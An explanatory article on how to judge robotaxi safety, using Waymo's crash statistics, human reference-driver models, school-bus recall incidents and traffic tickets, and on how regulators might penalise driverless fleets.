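Suppose the child appears 5.15 metres ahead and the car brakes at 7 m/s². At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), the car travels 1.5 metres during a 0.2-second delay, leaving 3.6 metres for braking. If the delay is 0.5 seconds, it travels 3.8 metres and has less than 1.4 metres left.

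| Approach speed | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.2 s | Hits at about 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.5 s | Hits at about 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 1.6 s | Hits at 17 mph |
| 15 mph | 0.2 s | Stops 0.6 m short |
| 12 mph | 0.5 s | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 12 mph | 1.6 s | Hits at 12 mph |

The top two rows reproduce Waymo's figures with delays that differ by only 0.3 seconds. Other values would fit equally well, such as harder braking with a smaller difference in delay. At the same approach speed, the machine's faster response makes the impact much milder, as Waymo says.

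The driver who approaches at 12 mph supports Koopman, because this driver reacts no faster than the attentive human at 17 mph but still stops in time. With its 0.2-second delay, the self-driving car would have needed to slow even less, to 15 mph, which was the limit in the zone it had just left. A slower car might also have missed the child by arriving later, because she was still running.

The last row gives a reason to doubt Koopman's confidence that a careful human would have avoided the crash. A driver who takes as long as 1.6 seconds to respond would have to approach at about 6 mph to stop in time. A driver who expects a child to run out, and already has a foot over the brake, will probably respond faster, but how much faster would have to be measured. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would at least show what the girl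 was doing before she emerged.

A deeper problem with the "same situation" is that the modelled human is given whatever speed the car had chosen. If the car had approached at the full 25 mph, with the same distances and delays, it would have hit the child at about 21 mph, and the modelled human would have hit her at 25 mph. The car would still have beaten its benchmark, despite hitting her more than three times as fast as it actually did.

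### Putting caution into the model

*Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* reports that Waymo has since replaced NIEON, the model behind the 14 mph figure. Waymo (2026) introduced its replacement, Reference Driver (ReD), in June. The company says NIEON models when a person might react, whereas ReD also models how the person chooses between braking and swerving, and can show how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids it.

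*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains the research behind the model, a collaboration between Waymo and Delft University of Technology. The modelled driver estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how quickly that size grows. The driver predicts many possible paths for that vehicle, at first favouring those that obey the rules of the road. Surprise accumulates as the driver's current plan looks worse, and once the total passes a threshold, the driver searches for a new plan.

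In one simulation, the car is following another at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds behind, when the front car brakes hard. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake. The total delay, 1.4 seconds here, depends on the situation.

The model also reproduces human failures. In a British driving simulator, an oncoming car steered into the participants' lane at one of three angles. Most people avoided a crash when the angle was steep or shallow, but most crashed at the medium angle, probably because they couldn't tell where the other car was going. The model crashed about 82% of the time at the medium angle. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to about 52%.

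This is good evidence that the model behaves like a person, but not that it behaves like a careful one. A regulator would have to decide how many plans a competent driver can consider in a second, and that choice would change the pass mark. The three published tests all involve another vehicle that brakes, swerves or pulls out. None includes a pedestrian or covers how fast to drive past a queue of parents outside a school.

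Current reference driver models mostly describe how soon and how well a driver reacts to a visible danger. They largely leave out anticipation, such as choosing a lower speed, a wider gap or a different street before there is anything to react to. The fuzzy model does brake early, but only for a vehicle it can already see, and it shows how easily anticipation can lead to unnecessary braking.

Testers could start the replay earlier, such as when the car turns into the school's street, and use the driver model to set the speed. They would first need to know what careful drivers do there. Databases of hard-braking events don't contain this information, so researchers would have to record competent people driving past schools on mornings when nothing happens.

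## Judging the fleet by its crashes and violations

Once a fleet has driven enough miles, regulators can compare it with real drivers instead of a simulated one by counting its crashes and how often it breaks the law. The two counts can lead to different conclusions. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but federal investigators want to know why the cars kept passing stopped school buses.

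### Counting the same kind of crash

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, but companies and human drivers report different crashes. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact involving a self-driving car. By contrast, more than half of American crashes in 2019 went unreported to police, including about a third of those that injured someone. Comparing raw counts would therefore make self-driving cars look much worse than they are.

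In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to correct for this on behalf of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged for each whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% and kept only those. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas and years. They left out freeways, which those cars didn't yet use.

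Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

That result depends on the researchers' judgement. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved Waymo's driverless cars, and counting all 372 would give a rate of 7.4 per million, well above the human rate. The researchers left out 308 of these, and Waymo would only match human drivers if about 139 of those exclusions were wrong. That is unlikely, since only 16% of the dismissed reports, across all companies, mention any police involvement. Many were very light contacts. In an older version of its safety hub, Waymo estimated that 45% of its reported crashes changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph.

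The comparison also depends on location, because Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, where people crash almost twice as often per mile as in San Francisco. Human drivers covering Waymo's mileage in each city, at that city's human crash rate, would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, so the overall figure still holds after adjusting for location. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco comparison may be unfair to Waymo, because the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city.

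### How many miles are enough?

Crashes are partly a matter of luck, so a fleet with few of them may just have been lucky. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, a range of rates that fit the data reasonably well. When the human sample is very large, as it is here, the interval depends almost entirely on the fleet's number of crashes, N. Its ends are roughly the measured ratio divided and multiplied by

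e^(1.96/√N)

With 64 crashes, this factor is 1.28. With three crashes it is 3.1, and the comparison says very little. The results from Teoh and colleagues show the difference:

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
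| Being hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The second and third rows cover only crashes between two vehicles. Waymo's cars clearly run into the car ahead less often than people do. People may also run into Waymos less often than into each other, but that is less certain. The study can't show whether Waymo's cars were safer or more dangerous for cyclists.

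Judging a fleet by deaths takes the most miles. Human drivers in these areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so Waymo's clean record over that distance is weak evidence that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower than theirs. RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles is much larger because it is the distance needed to estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20% of its true value. A new fleet has driven far less than either distance, which is one reason Britain's draft principles set no numerical target.

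### Waymo's figures and the insurance claims

Waymo's own newest figures, from September 2026, cover 271 million driverless miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, with larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists. The overall reduction in injury crashes is 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), and the reduction in serious crashes is 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

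These percentages imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. With 185 crashes, chance has little effect on the estimate. The figures for serious injuries are less precise. In its previous update, covering 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, regardless of who was at fault. That is 47 fewer crashes according to its safety hub, so the cars had about three where human drivers would have had 50. The true reduction could plausibly be from about 81% to 98%.

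Waymo's human benchmark is about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.49 in the insurance institute's study, partly because Waymo's researchers added an estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo also counts more injury crashes involving its own cars, about 0.7 per million miles against the institute's 0.28. The two methods produce different injury crash rates but nearly the same reduction, 82% and 81%, and that agreement is better evidence than either figure alone.

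Insurance claims offer another comparison, because people who lose money in a crash have a reason to claim even if they never call the police. In *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. But the injury result is based on two claims, compared with an expected 26, and such claims can take years to settle.

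### What the comparisons leave out

Both benchmarks describe people as they drive, including the drunk and the distracted. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate comparison but caution that a fleet isn't "safe" just because it crashes less often than people do. The British standard is the careful and competent driver, whose crash rate nobody has measured. If such drivers crashed half as often as the average, their rate on the institute's figures would be about 2.03 crashes per million miles, still above Waymo's 1.28. Waymo's rate would be the higher one if they crashed a quarter as often as the average.

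Robotaxis also drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes the institute examined were empty. Of those, 81% were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55% of the occupied ones. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, Waymo's injury rate would have been roughly 74% below the human rate instead of 81%.

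Waymo's crash rate also depends on whether empty miles are counted. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. If half of the miles in the institute's study were empty, Waymo had 2.56 crashes for every million miles with a passenger, only 37% below the human rate. That figure is fairer if the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves. If they would have taken a taxi, the gap between Waymo and human drivers is larger, because taxis also drive empty miles.

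The institute's study is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and most release little or none, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable rate for the other fleets. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require companies to report mileage by month and place. They also say that reading every crash report by hand won't remain practical as fleets grow.

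### Stopped school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. Texas law also requires drivers to stay stopped. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and estimated that it covered 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

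Waymo traced the problem to a software release of 20 August. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long been programmed to stay out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how they predicted what other vehicles would do, and that reasonable aim came into conflict with another, stopping for school buses. A car would stop for a school bus, wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

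Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its safety board reviewed the problem, along with data on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to issue a recall. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles eight days later. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that the incidents continued, with the Austin school district counting five violations in November and another on 1 December. By then the district had documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the road. Atlanta's public schools recorded six. The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations,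 wrote to ask whether the company would.

One case after the fix had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin came towards a school bus that was loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it.

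Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus within moments. The Waymo at least stopped, so it behaved better than any of them by the standard of common practice, but it failed by the standard of the traffic code or of a careful driver. The November fix couldn't have prevented this, because the software referred the question to a person, who gave the wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymos to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. The agency found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential. The query will also examine what caused the later incidents, and it could lead to a new or wider recall.

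Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026) reports the same response in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

Neither statement shows whether the cars have improved. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so most incidents could have happened later even if they became rarer. Outsiders can't calculate a rate without the total number of incidents and the number of school buses the cars met. Waymo's statement covers citations, not violations, and the months since March include the school summer holidays. The recall was meant to stop these violations, so NHTSA would still have reason to ask about them even if the rate had fallen.

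None of these incidents appears in Waymo's crash rate, because the cars hit nobody. The rate is also an average over years and many software versions, so one faulty release can run for two months without noticeably changing it.

### A ticket with no driver

A police officer normally gives a traffic ticket to the driver. Parking tickets are simpler, because many cities issue them to the vehicle and the owner pays. Austin does this, and Waymo told the Wall Street Journal that it expects to be treated no differently, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*.

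States have had to decide who counts as the driver when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, even if nobody is in the car. A 2025 Texas law also requires companies to get state authorisation, which the state can suspend. In California, an officer who stopped a driverless car for an illegal turn had nobody to cite. Assembly Bill 1777, which the state passed in 2024, lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" from July 2026.

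Self-driving cars that block emergency services have prompted further rules. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes as many as five Waymos obstructing police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin. California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*), which is a lenient limit when someone is badly injured.

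Fines alone have not stopped Waymo's cars from parking illegally in San Francisco. The Last Driver License Holder's *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (2026) reports that the city gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, compared with 589 in all of 2024. The fines for the 8,309 tickets came to $957,008. The most common offence was stopping in a transit zone, and others included double parking and blocking bike lanes.

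Mario Herger, the site's author, blames the city more than the company. He argues that taxis have to stop somewhere and that private cars, which sit unused most of the time, occupy nearly all the legal spaces. He has a point about the shortage of kerb space, but 577 of the tickets came from a single address near Fisherman's Wharf. A human taxi driver who kept getting tickets there would probably start using the next street. Waymo could move the pick-up point for every car at once, and the shortage of space probably doesn't fully explain why it hadn't.

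### Can a company have points on its licence?

A fine deters people because it hurts them. In 2026, San Francisco's parking fines have cost Waymo roughly $73,000 a month. Hubbard reports that the company gave 1.53 million rides in California in September. If half of those were in San Francisco, the fines come to about 10 cents a ride, which a company can treat as a cost of doing business. Austin's school-bus tickets were $300 each, so all 19 violations would have cost $5,700. To change a company's behaviour, a fine has to rise with repeat offences or with the company's revenue.

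Licence points don't account for mileage, so a fleet would collect them too quickly. In California, a driver who collects four points in a year can lose their licence. Suppose a driver gets one point for every million miles. At 12,000 miles a year, that driver would take about 83 years to get one point. Waymo's total rose by about 51 million miles between its last two updates, or roughly 4 million a week, so a fleet with the same record would reach four points in about a week. A points system for fleets would have to count violations per mile and separate out the ones that endanger people.

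Taking away the licence is also a blunt penalty when one "driver" is operating thousands of cars. A better option is for regulators to restrict where or when the cars drive, as Austin's school district wanted for the hours around the school day. This removes the danger immediately and gives the company a strong reason to fix the software.

Police discretion also works differently with a fleet. An officer may let a human driver off with a warning because the mistake seems minor and the driver seems sorry. With a fleet, twenty officers in twenty places might each forgive the same mistake without anyone noticing the repetition. Officers could still decide not to fine the company, but they would need to record every violation where a regulator could see the pattern. Austin's school district could show a pattern because its buses have cameras and it kept a list.

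### Does a good record excuse a violation?

The case for leniency starts with the injuries the cars prevent. Suppose a regulator grounded Waymo's whole fleet for three months over its school-bus violations. The cars would drive about 51 million fewer miles. At the rates in Waymo's September figures, they would have about 35 injury crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have about 193. If people drove all those miles instead, there would be about 160 more injury crashes. If half the miles were empty and nobody replaced them, there would still be about 60 more. As far as the public record shows, no school-bus violation has injured a child, so the ban would almost certainly do more harm than the violations have.

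People who take this view also argue that self-driving cars should be compared with real drivers. Five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin, and nobody proposes to ban human driving there. Holding machines to a standard that people routinely miss, they say, keeps more people behind the wheel, where they do more damage than the machines would.

The opposing view is that an average doesn't show who bears the risk. A child getting off a bus gains nothing from a passenger's safer ride across town, and the law has special rules for school buses because children can't be relied on to look before they cross. Koopman and Widen's argument about negligence also applies here, since a good record should not entitle a company to an exemption. Violations can also reveal a fault before it shows up in the crash statistics, by which time cars will have hit children.

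These two views conflict less than they seem to. The injury figures are a good reason not to ground the fleet, but not a reason to excuse the violation, because Waymo can make its cars stop for school buses without making them less safe elsewhere. The argument from averages would be stronger if obeying the rule made cars more dangerous, but then the rule should be changed for everyone.

Waymo's decision in December 2025 supports this. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and it recalled the software anyway.
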